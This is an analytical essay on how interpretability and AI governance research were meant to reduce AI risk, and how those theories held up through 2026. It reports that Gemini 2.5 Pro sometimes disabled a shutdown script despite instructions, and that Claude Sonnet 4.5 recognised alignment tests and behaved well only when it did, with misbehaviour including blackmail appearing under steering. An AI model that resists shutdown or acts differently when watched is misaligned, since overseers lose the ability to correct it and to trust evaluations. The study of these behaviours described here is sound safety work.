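Later in 2025, interpretability researchers helped check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. However, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action, so the tests no longer measured how it would behave in ordinary use.

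Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic worked around this with a steering vector. To make one, researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and record the difference in its internal activity. Subtracting that difference while the model works makes it act less as if it were in a test. With the vector in place, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8 per cent of cases.

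This account comes from Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a team at a rival company that admired the work and discussed methods with Lindsey. The 8 per cent is better as evidence that the 0 was wrong than as an estimate of the true rate. Subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and it might also have changed the behaviour in other ways, a problem Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of such work. According to Lindsey, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which vector the researchers pick.

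Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers examined Gemini 3 Pro, and the company's safety report on the model briefly discusses their findings. They used language models to search its training records for odd behaviour, without needing to look inside the network. They found some awareness of being tested and some apparent frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading".

### Google DeepMind changes its approach

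Nanda had moved to Google DeepMind, where he ran the mechanistic interpretability team. In May 2025, he wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he did not expect current methods, whether or not they used interpretability, to provide a highly reliable way to check superintelligent systems. He thought interpretability still deserved investment as one layer of defence among several. One difficulty is that researchers can find signs of deception, but to show there is none they would have to be sure they had not missed any. That July, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully.

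Around 1 December the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It was disappointed by its own and others' progress, and existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, in large models that use tools and reason at length in writing. The team did not ask everyone to stop, and allowed that the ambitious approach might succeed with more time. But it thought an additional researcher would usually do more good by choosing a concrete safety problem, finding a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first.

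Sparse autoencoders were its main example of work without such a task. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reproduce a model's activity more accurately with fewer features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough or what a given level would make possible. The team learned more when it tried to use the features. It had predicted that a classifier built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was largely false. Using them to make a model forget things also went poorly. However, the features were good for discovery, and revealed, for example, that models have internal signals for whether they know facts about a person or thing. The team kept using sparse autoencoders for discovery but gave them lower priority.

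Another case supports Segerie's central claim even more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through math problems and had been told that it would shut down after asking for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first, though its behavior looked like self-protection. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had planned to try more elaborate methods but no longer needed them.

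Google DeepMind published new theories of change in a companion post. One is that if a model puts a security flaw into important code, interpretability might supply evidence about whether it was scheming or mistaken. The team thought this would be much easier than proving that a model is aligned. Nanda's 2022 auditing theory had required something close to such a proof, since developers were to release a model only if they were confident that it was safe. Another theory is that interpretability can rescue other safety work, as it did with Anthropic's tests. The team also wants probes that monitor models in use. These need little extra compute because they reuse computation that the model already performs, and Google DeepMind cites work in which they were good at detecting misuse.

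Others also took this approach, and the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on practical interpretability of this kind. Commenting on the team's announcement, a critic who had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an earlier research agenda, thanked Nanda for changing course openly, since "most people pivot quietly". He also thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

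### Which of the 19 theories have evidence?

The theory that the group ranked first, that interpretability speeds up alignment research, has the best support. Lindsey's team used a vector from a single pair of prompts, and only a partial understanding of the model, to repair a test that other safety researchers relied on. This also counts against Segerie's view that the theory depended on the others succeeding. But one repaired test doesn't show that interpretability speeds up research in general, and the team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows how much effort can go into work that yields little.

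Interpretability has partial support as an auditing tool. It made one audit more informative but did not show that the audited model was safe. The best results on deception come from models in which researchers had planted something to find. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal practised extracting it. Such exercises show that the tools can find some planted goals, but not how often they would miss a goal that nobody had planted.

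Researchers have mostly not needed to look inside AI models to get evidence on threat models. Prompting produced the early demonstrations of deception, and written reasoning explained the shutdown case. Sonnet 4.5 is a partial exception, because removing its awareness of being tested revealed behaviour that the ordinary test had missed.

Some early laboratory results suggest that interpretability could improve training. Researchers supervised by Google DeepMind's team removed a model's internal activity for an unwanted concept while training the model further, so that it would not learn to rely on the concept. This is close to Nanda's idea of rewarding models for the right reasons. Google DeepMind says such methods would have to succeed on a much larger scale before a developer used them in its production systems.

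Microscope AI has one good case. Segerie credits Schut and colleagues with finding new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and teaching them to skilled players. But chess is a narrow domain, and people do run AlphaZero as an agent, whereas Nanda pictured a model that nobody deploys. As for training AI systems to interpret others, researchers now have AI agents that carry out parts of an interpretability investigation, but they haven't shown that a trusted agent can inspect a much more capable system.

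Almost no results support the theories that interpretability will help predict what future AI systems can do. Segerie gave his 2023 verdict on these theories one of his highest ratings, and Google DeepMind's list of the field's successes includes no forecast of a future system's abilities.

The theories in which interpretability helps by influencing other people also lack evidence. Anthropic's audit could be an early step toward a norm, but other companies are not yet expected to do the same. No one who defended interpretability in these exchanges cited a regulator that had written a rule because of it, or a company that had slowed down because it could inspect a competitor's model. The lack of evidence fits the group's ranking, but researchers had also spent their time on the uses they ranked highly, so evidence was more likely to appear for those uses.

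Nanda's list does not include the low-compute probes for misuse. His theories about checking models all concern models that might be misaligned. A misuse probe instead detects attempts to get dangerous help from a model that does what users ask. It can do this without an explanation of how the model works, as long as some signal reliably accompanies such requests.

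## What theories of impact did AI governance researchers state for their own work?

Governance researchers rarely build AI systems or pass laws, so their work can usually help only by influencing someone who does. Nanda's discussion group ranked such theories lowest for interpretability, but governance researchers have few others. Allan Dafoe explained in a September 2020 essay how he thought this influence would work.

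Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The field was tiny. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an 80,000 Hours interview from before his research agenda came out in August 2018, he said the group had almost a dozen people. GovAI's annual report (2018) described the field as "in its infancy".

### Three pictures of advanced AI

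Whom a researcher should try to influence depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like, and Dafoe described three possibilities. In the superintelligence perspective, which he associates with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one AI agent becomes far more capable than any human. The danger is that it does not do what people want and they permanently lose control. A race increases this danger by giving each developer a reason to cut corners on safety. Someone who holds this view and expects the change to come suddenly should concentrate on helping the few groups most likely to build such a system develop good safety expertise and a good culture.

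In the ecology perspective, there are many AI systems, some like agents and others like services or corporations. Together, or working with people, they can do strategically important things that humans otherwise could not. Dafoe's examples include Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which machine workers displace humans from the economy without a single moment of takeover. Critch's software-run companies would also fit here.

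The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. On this view, even unremarkable AI could make surveillance cheaper, reduce the share of income that goes to workers, or shift military power. Dafoe thought this perspective was the closest of the three to what most economists and policy analysts believed.

The ecology and general-purpose perspectives bring out what Dafoe calls structural risks. In an accident or criminal misuse of a system, someone could have prevented the harm shortly beforehand by being more careful or better motivated. Dafoe contrasts this with the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change without any one person or group being clearly to blame. His slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, draw on work with Remco Zwetsloot and list eight sources of structural risk,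 including unclear responsibility and competitive incentives.

One of his examples is nuclear war. If AI makes an enemy's hidden missiles easier to find, by improving the analysis of satellite images and undersea sensor data, a country that fears losing its weapons may be tempted to fire first. Each improvement could look like sensible defence to the people who make it. Another is what he calls value erosion, in which competition pushes companies and countries to give up anything that slows them down, such as privacy or relative equality.

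A theory of impact for structural risks has to work through institutions, because nobody can stop the harm at the last minute. Dafoe defended such indirect work by comparing it to cancer prevention, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than spending on chemotherapy. The comparison shows that an indirect route can be better, but researchers have measured how much smoking contributes to cancer, while Dafoe gave no estimate of how much any of his structural factors adds to existential risk.

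He wanted people to work on all three perspectives, and to build a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island". He admitted that this makes setting priorities harder, because someone who gives each topic a little weight has to compare them all and can't simply ignore most of them.

### Papers or people?

In Dafoe's two-stage model, research produces assets that later help other people make good decisions. The model leaves open which assets matter most, and he described two views. In the product model, a funder pays for a written answer to an important question. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model well, because everyone knows beforehand what the result is for. In the field-building model, research is valuable mostly because it increases the number, skill, connections and authority of the people working on a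 problem.

Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written product. Research brings in experts from other disciplines, teaches the people who do it, gives authority to those with thoughtful views on long-term risks, and helps the field find, train and place junior researchers. He thought the written product mattered more in technical AI safety, but still accounted for less than half of the value.

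If a student writes a thesis on controlling AI chip exports and no official ever reads it, the thesis has achieved nothing under the product model. But if she joins a trade ministry two years later and is the only person there who knows how the chips reach their buyers, what she does with that knowledge counts as an effect of the research under the field-building model. By Dafoe's estimate, a reviewer who asked only who would use a project's findings would miss about four-fifths of the average project's value.

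The 80 per cent figure is Dafoe's judgement and he didn't derive it from cases. Because it is a share, it doesn't show how much good governance research did overall. It also doesn't imply that researchers should stop caring about their papers, since Dafoe thought that concentrating on good written work may be the best way to get the other benefits. Similarly, governments choose basic research projects mainly on scientific merit, but usually justify the spending by the expertise and spin-off businesses that a country gains.

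He also expected the product model to become more suitable when a problem is urgent and well defined and someone needs a written solution, for example when people have to draft a constitution for an important new institution. Even then, he thought, the drafters would rely on knowledge they had never written down.

### What happened in 1945 and 1946

Dafoe's main evidence for valuing people over papers is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and some of their political consequences. His writing was of some use, since according to Dafoe it helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, see in advance that only global control could prevent a catastrophic arms race.

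When governments tried to agree on control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details that Wells could not have known. These included quarrels between the United States and the Soviet Union over Eastern Europe, espionage, business interest in nuclear energy, the rules of the new United Nations, and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. The most serious plan was the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed that an international authority control the dangerous materials. Dafoe thought the plan would not have existed without technically brilliant people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented a version to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly.

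Dafoe concluded that a field needs experts on many global issues who can adapt what they know to the negotiation at hand and whom decision-makers already trust. He thought a plan for controlling AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail.

The case supports Dafoe's claim that details and individuals matter, but it is weaker evidence that expert advisers would change the outcome, since the attempt failed even though Bush and Oppenheimer were about as expert as anyone could be. A field that places its people close to power also increases the damage they do when they are wrong. Dafoe notes that Groves did much to persuade American officials that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time, which was false, and that he could do so because he controlled the information.

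Dafoe's 2018 research agenda mentions a more encouraging precedent, the arms control efforts that led toward the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It cites a 1992 article by Emanuel Adler on how communities of experts helped spread the idea of nuclear arms control. That would be a better model for field-building, since the experts had years to spread the idea and governments did sign a treaty. But Dafoe relied on the failure instead in the 2020 essay.

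### The agenda, standards and checkable claims

In his agenda, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading AI company expects to develop superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within 6 to 24 months if it makes a big push. He thought governance research should prepare the advice that companies, governments and others would need at that moment, above all on how to avoid a dangerous race. He considered good institutions close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. He deliberately did not rank the research questions, and instead told researchers to weigh importance, tractability, neglectedness and their own strengths. His simplest advice was to choose the ideas that most "grab you" and "start furiously working".

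In a more specific part of the agenda, Dafoe wanted people to settle certain arrangements early, while little was at stake. One example, which he developed with colleagues, is a "windfall clause", a company's promise to share with all of humanity any profits above an enormous threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The actor is the company, and the decision is to sign while such profits are still remote and the promise costs almost nothing. The expected effect is that everyone has a stake in the outcome. The weak link is that a company might not keep the promise once it had the trillion dollars.

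Cihon (2019), a GovAI research affiliate, described a longer path to impact in *Standards for AI Governance*. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards, which are formally voluntary. Their committees favour technical experts, so a single AI researcher who joins one can have unusual influence. She might help write a standard that requires laboratories to complete a safety checklist before starting a project. Governments could then put the standard into law or require it of their suppliers, and multinational companies could require it of their contractors. The laboratories would follow similar safety practices and have more reason to trust one another.

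The middle steps of this chain have precedents. Companies held over 360,000 certificates for ISO's environmental management standard in 2017, in 171 countries, although certification can cost more than $100,000 per site. A company that has to obey a rule in one large market may lobby for it elsewhere. For example, after the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, the chemical firm DuPont sought a global ban on them. But Cihon acknowledged that the environmental standard had not solved the larger environmental problems. He expected AI standards to help but not to be a complete solution, and in *AI & Global Governance* (2019) he called them "a first step".

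The first link looked weak when he wrote. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into ISO's work on AI, and none sat on the British one. Governments were more interested. A presidential order made international AI standards a priority in February 2019, and that August NIST (2019), the American standards agency, argued in a federal plan that the government had to take an active role for America to lead in AI. Six years later few firms had adopted formal AI standards, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

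A harder problem is that the pressures that spread standards act mostly on products. World Trade Organization rules, which push countries to use international standards, cover only products and their related processes. The most dangerous work may take place in a laboratory long before anyone sells anything. Cihon conceded that standards for fundamental research had no precedent and thought they were unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers.

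He also considered that standards could backfire, because they make products easier to sell across borders, which could bring more money into AI and intensify the race. His best answer was that companies and governments would write efficiency standards whether or not safety researchers took part, so joining the committees would mainly affect how much the standards addressed safety.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed trust more directly. It is about mechanisms that would let people outside a company verify claims about AI development. Dafoe, one of its many authors, cites it in his essay for the idea that better verification could help countries coordinate. This might work because, as Dafoe conjectured in the agenda, rivals will cooperate more readily if everyone can easily see who is complying and if being cheated would do them little harm.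 He thought AI looked unpromising on both counts, but that technical research might improve them.

Verification can make an agreement possible without making either side more honest. Suppose a country gains 10 from an agreement to develop AI cautiously if its rival complies, loses 30 if the rival secretly cheats, and gets 0 if it doesn't sign. It should sign only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will comply. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to limit the loss to 5, it needs to be only just over 33 per cent sure.

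This chain works only if companies or governments give outsiders access. It helps that the report's lead authors included people at OpenAI, one of the developers that would have to give it. The claims outsiders can check must also be the ones that matter. An inspector might confirm that a company ran every safety test it promised and still not know whether its model was safe. Dafoe's agenda had left open how well outsiders could observe whether an AI system is safe.

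| Work | What researchers supply | Who decides | The decision | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe's agenda, 2018 | Advice on AI politics and institutions | AI companies and governments | How to act when a breakthrough looks near | Nobody rushes into a dangerous race |
| Cihon, 2019 | Safety expertise on standards committees | Committees, then governments and large buyers | To write safety into a standard, then to require it | Laboratories work more safely and trust one another more |
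| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Ways to check developers' claims | Developers, then their rivals and governments | To allow checks, then to rely on them in an agreement | Less reason to cut corners |
| Dafoe's essay, 2020 | Skilled and trusted people, as well as papers | Whoever has power at the time | Unknown in advance | Better decisions |

### Could a field-building theory fail?

Cihon's theory could be shown to be wrong. If committees ignored the safety researchers, or laboratories obtained certificates without changing what they did, it would be clear which step had failed. The theory in Dafoe's essay is much harder to refute. If governments sign a treaty on AI, researchers can credit the advisers their field trained, and if no treaty is signed, they can say the field trained too few. A former student can be counted as influencing an AI company from inside after joining it, or as a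 credible critic after resigning. Weiss had warned evaluators about theories this loose in 1995.

Field-building can also serve as a fallback justification for theories that look more specific. Cihon told researchers that joining standards committees early would build "career capital and institutional knowledge" for later efforts. That is probably true, but it means a researcher whose standard failed could still say the work had succeeded.

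Defenders of field-building can reply that the theory is vague about the decision because nobody knows which decision will matter. Suppose one of ten equally likely crises will occur. A report on one of them that would help half the time if that crisis came has a 5 per cent chance of helping. A trained adviser who would help one time in ten, whichever crisis came, has a 10 per cent chance. The report is much easier to evaluate but half as likely to be useful. If researchers became 40 per cent sure which crisis was coming, a report on that one would have a 20 per cent chance of helping and would be the better choice. Dafoe expected the product model to become more suitable as problems became clearer for the same reason.

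Defenders can add that the theory makes testable predictions, provided that someone writes them down beforehand. A funder could record how many people work in the field, which government offices employ them, and whom officials call for advice, and state what results would count as failure after five years. It could also compare people who narrowly won a fellowship with people who narrowly missed one. If six of twenty winners and three of twenty others were advising governments five years later, the gap could easily be chance, so several funders would have to pool their results.

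Historians can test the later steps, as Dafoe did informally when he named the people who produced, nearly stopped and distorted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. But they need records, and much of this field's work is private. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* covers mostly published work, and by its own estimate captures at most about 70 per cent of the research on many of the field's questions. Judging the field by its papers would therefore miss some of the advice it gives, but outsiders cannot check the value of private advice.

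This reply justifies some spending on field-building, particularly in 2018 or 2020, when there were few researchers and nobody knew what governments would ask for. It supports the first stage of Dafoe's model better than the second. A funder can count trained people and find out where they work, but a count of advisers doesn't show whether their advice was good. Groves, for example, would have scored very well on access whether or not his advice was good.

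Dafoe's view that written answers matter more as problems become urgent suggests a harder test. If the investment has worked, officials drafting rules for AI should turn to people from the field, and those people should be able to produce specific, usable text quickly. If either doesn't happen, the theory has failed just when its benefits were supposed to appear.

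## How have the governance theories of 2018–2021 fared against events?

Governments began writing rules for advanced AI in earnest in 2023, so there are now nearly four years of events to compare with the theories of Dafoe, Critch, Cihon and Brundage. Each theory claims that something will happen, such as a law requiring audits, and that research will have helped to bring it about. The public record to early December 2026 is fairly good on what happened and much poorer on why. Officials rarely write down where an idea came from, and there were other strong causes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians who had never thought about AI needed a policy on it. In July 2026 many AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and American regulators responded to that too.

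In the table, "not yet tested" means that the occasion hasn't come, or came too recently to judge.

| Theory | Held | Failed | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-building | People from the early groups reached governments, safety institutes and developers | Much of what they helped put into American policy did not outlast a change of president | Whether their advice was better than what officials would otherwise have had |
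| Technical work that makes demands feasible | Laws require evaluations and transparency, and audits come next | Feasible bills still died when politicians opposed them | Whether the audits will find anything |
| Standards | Companies can now get a certificate for an AI standard | The committees were too slow to supply rules for the most powerful models | Whether certified companies behave more safely |
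| Preparation for international agreement | The United States and China have begun to talk | The main American commitment of 2023 lasted fifteen months | Whether prepared experts can help two rivals agree on limits |

### Where did the early governance researchers go?

By the time governments wanted advice, several people from the early groups held the relevant jobs or had the trust of those who did, as the field-building theory predicted.

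| Person | Around 2018–2021 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Directed GovAI | Leads work on governance and frontier safety at Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Ran research at GovAI | OpenAI, then chief technology officer of the UK's AI safety institute, and from 2025 the prime minister's adviser on AI |
| Miles Brundage | Researcher at Oxford, then OpenAI | Left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers |
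| Markus Anderljung | Researcher at GovAI | Helped to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank | On OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Founded CSET in 2019 | President Biden's White House, then head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation |

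These are the best-known cases, so they don't give a success rate. Estimating one would require tracing everyone who passed through the early groups, including those who left the field, and comparing them with similar people who never joined. Still, GovAI had only about a dozen people in 2018, and few groups of that size supply both a prime minister's adviser and a senior figure at a leading developer.

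It is harder to tie a particular decision to any of these theories. The best case is the code of practice published in July 2025 under the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act set out the duties of general-purpose model makers in broad terms, and the code spelled out how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts, including Anderljung as a vice-chair, drafted it. Its safety chapter says makers of the most powerful models should bring in independent outside evaluators in most cases. This is close to what Dafoe hoped for, since someone from the field was there when officials needed specific text, and most of the leading companies signed the code.

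It is less clear what the code would have lacked without him. About a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting. Another of the thirteen, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, by his own account came to worry about catastrophic risk after ChatGPT, not through the early governance groups. The code would probably have had a chapter on safety anyway.

In the United States, critics of the field are often the ones who credit it with influence. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the order. Politico presented this as a problem because much of RAND's funding for AI work came from a foundation close to effective altruism. CSET's staff had also helped make the case for the limits on computing hardware that the United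 States imposed on China in October 2022.

OpenAI's board shows that access can be insufficient. Toner, who came from the field, held the sort of post that a field-building funder would count as a success. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, investors objected, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

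The obvious rival explanation for all this is ChatGPT. It explains why governments suddenly wanted advisers, but not why they hired these particular ones. Dafoe had also expected a moment of this kind, though he didn't know what would cause it. A sceptic can answer that there were few candidates in 2023, and that officials would otherwise have hired from companies and universities. Even if that is right, I think field-building may have mattered a good deal, because somebody recruited from a developer might have given different advice. Judging whether that advice would have been worse requires comparing the advice itself, most of which is private.

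Dafoe had also thought that written answers would matter more once a problem became urgent. The field did less well at having such answers ready. *Advanced AI Governance*, the literature review mentioned earlier, dates from 2023, the year in which governments started asking for proposals. It notes that there was more organised literature on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, though it does list proposals ranging from licensing to a pause in development.

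### Did research make the new laws possible?

Critch expected research to make a demand on AI developers look achievable, after which lawmakers would feel able to impose it. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that a task force work out how to carry out and pay for third-party audits of AI systems. Lawmakers have since imposed or proposed several duties of the kind they had in mind:

- Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models. Those who make the most powerful ones must evaluate them and report serious incidents.
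- New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028.
- California's AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors.
- The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, deals with risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

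Events have therefore gone roughly as Critch expected, but that doesn't show that research was the cause. Koen Holtman had objected in 2020 that governments could regulate AI developers without any new science, as they do makers of medical devices. A failed Utah bill, HB 286, helps to separate the two views because it required so little. It applied to developers above the same threshold, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Its main requirements, described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), appear in the table beside those of the laws.

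| Duty | Where | Does it depend on new research? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | New York; Utah's failed bill | No |
| Report incidents | EU; New York; Utah's failed bill, within 15 days | Hardly, though someone has to define an incident |
| Let whistleblowers sue | Utah's failed bill | No |
| Evaluate models for serious risks | EU | Yes |
| Accept independent audits | Illinois | Partly, since auditors need tests and criteria |

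Holtman is right about the duties that need only paperwork, but Critch's account fits evaluation better. In 2020 hardly anyone knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities. A few years later several groups were doing it, so legislators could realistically require it. But most of that work came after ChatGPT, when legislators were already drafting. The European Commission's first version of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament added duties for them in 2023. Research and legislative demand grew together, so it is hard to say how much one drove the other.

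The laws also match Critch's scores only in part. Most of these duties concern accountability, one of the fields he favoured. He also rated interpretability and computational social choice highly, but none of the duties in the table requires a developer to explain how its model works internally, or involves using an algorithm to combine people's preferences.

Utah's bill also shows that a feasible demand can fail for other reasons. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, later said he had withdrawn it and would bring it back. California's governor had already vetoed a 2024 bill that would have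 required yearly audits. Both cases are consistent with Critch's theory, since he did not claim that lawmakers always adopt achievable rules. The passage of a rule that nobody knew how to comply with would count against it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions proposals for mandatory kill switches and for bans on superintelligence. If Congress adopted a kill switch before engineers had a reliable one, Critch's theory would look much weaker.

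In the debate Keith describes, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argued that differing state rules are confusing and costly, especially for small firms. Critch had pictured companies complaining that nobody knows how to do what the public wants, but industry is mostly not making that complaint in 2026. Research may have taken that excuse away, or companies may never have needed it against duties as simple as publishing a plan.

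#### What else could explain the laws?

The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain the European and New York laws, but they may explain what federal agencies did afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several leading AI companies after a series of breaches by AI agents, most notably of Hugging Face, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act also followed the Hugging Face attack by less than two weeks, but that is very little time to write a bill, and Crowell & Moring date a bill of his on frontier models to June.

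Voters are another possible cause. One exit poll in the November 2026 midterms found that 56 per cent of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is weak evidence that voters worry about AI catastrophes, because it put AI and data centres in one question, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Democrats won both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November, sixteen days after the vote, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a change that would let states keep laws more protective than the bill. The timing suggests that the election influenced this change more than any research result did.

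A federal law is still some way off. The president and the new Congress belong to different parties, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

Audits will be the better test of Critch's theory, since they need methods that may not be ready. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of AI systems. In her opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) finds a "giant loophole" in the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. Her firm would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but the question in the article's summary, who audits the auditors, is fair, and a register like California's is one way to start answering it. If Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and auditors can check only whether a company followed its own plan, the law will have come before the research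 needed to make it useful.

### Did standards spread?

Cihon's chain runs from experts on committees to standards that governments and large customers require, and part of it has happened. In December 2023 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can pay an outside body to certify that they meet it. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The standard requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records. It sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company could hold a certificate and release a dangerous model.

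The committees did worse on the harder task of turning the AI Act's general duties into technical detail. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the standards to support the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The EU did not wait for standards on general-purpose models, and the thirteen experts wrote their code for these models in under a year. Cihon thought a single expert could have unusual influence on a committee, and that was roughly true of the code. But the code is not a formal standard and no international body adopted it, so it lacks the route to other countries that his theory depended on. Publication norms, which the same research groups discussed after OpenAI held back a language model in 2019, never became a formal standard either.

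Companies are now writing some standards for themselves. The six signatories of the White House accord committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In one respect this goes further than Cihon hoped. He knew of no precedent for standards covering research before a product exists, and the accord's controls apply while a company is training a model as well as after its release. But when each company sets its own rules, its rivals have little reason to trust it.

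The evidence for his account of why standards spread is mixed. He expected a company under strict rules in one market to lobby for the same rules elsewhere, as DuPont did over ozone. American technology companies do want a single national rule. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates, based on its own assumptions, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. But CCIA has opposed strict state laws instead of trying to extend them. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, which he signed anyway. DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, but an AI developer that has to pay for audits has no comparable gain from making everyone else pay, unless the cost falls harder on its rivals.

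### Has preparation helped with international agreement?

Dafoe expected any early plan for international control to fail but still valued the work of making one, quoting Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". The prediction is hard to refute because the absence of any usable plan supports it. The fair test is whether governments reached agreements, whether those agreements lasted, and whether the negotiators had prepared for them.

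#### From the 2023 order to the 2026 accord

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The United States had been able to cite the order when it asked other countries to act, and the revocation undid most of the work researchers had put into it. An act of Congress would have been harder to repeal, but also much harder to pass in 2023. Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act, both with Republican sponsors, still used the order's threshold, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

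The policy that followed was mostly hostile to regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Then in June 2026, apparently because of the cyber risks of new models, he ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes both that order and the one-page accord of 29 September, which six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. They agreed to:

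- monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to get into systems without permission;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
- hire an outside auditor to check it again;
- have an independent committee of the board review the audits and see that the company fixes the problems.

The list resembles a layered arrangement that Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed for AI developers in 2022, but the resemblance is poor evidence that the governance literature influenced the accord. Schuett adapted his proposal from a risk management model that banks and other large firms already used, and the executives who signed the accord would have known that model from their own companies. Baker Botts attributes the accord to a meeting between the White House and company leaders.

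The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies and the government set dates. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and, in the White House's words as quoted by CNA, "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force. The first deadline has not passed, so it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their word.

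Even if they do, the accord would do little to support agreements between countries. An outsider checks the company, as Brundage and colleagues wanted, but the results go to the company's board. Audit reports that stay inside American companies would not make China more confident that the United States was keeping to an agreement.

#### The talks between the United States and China

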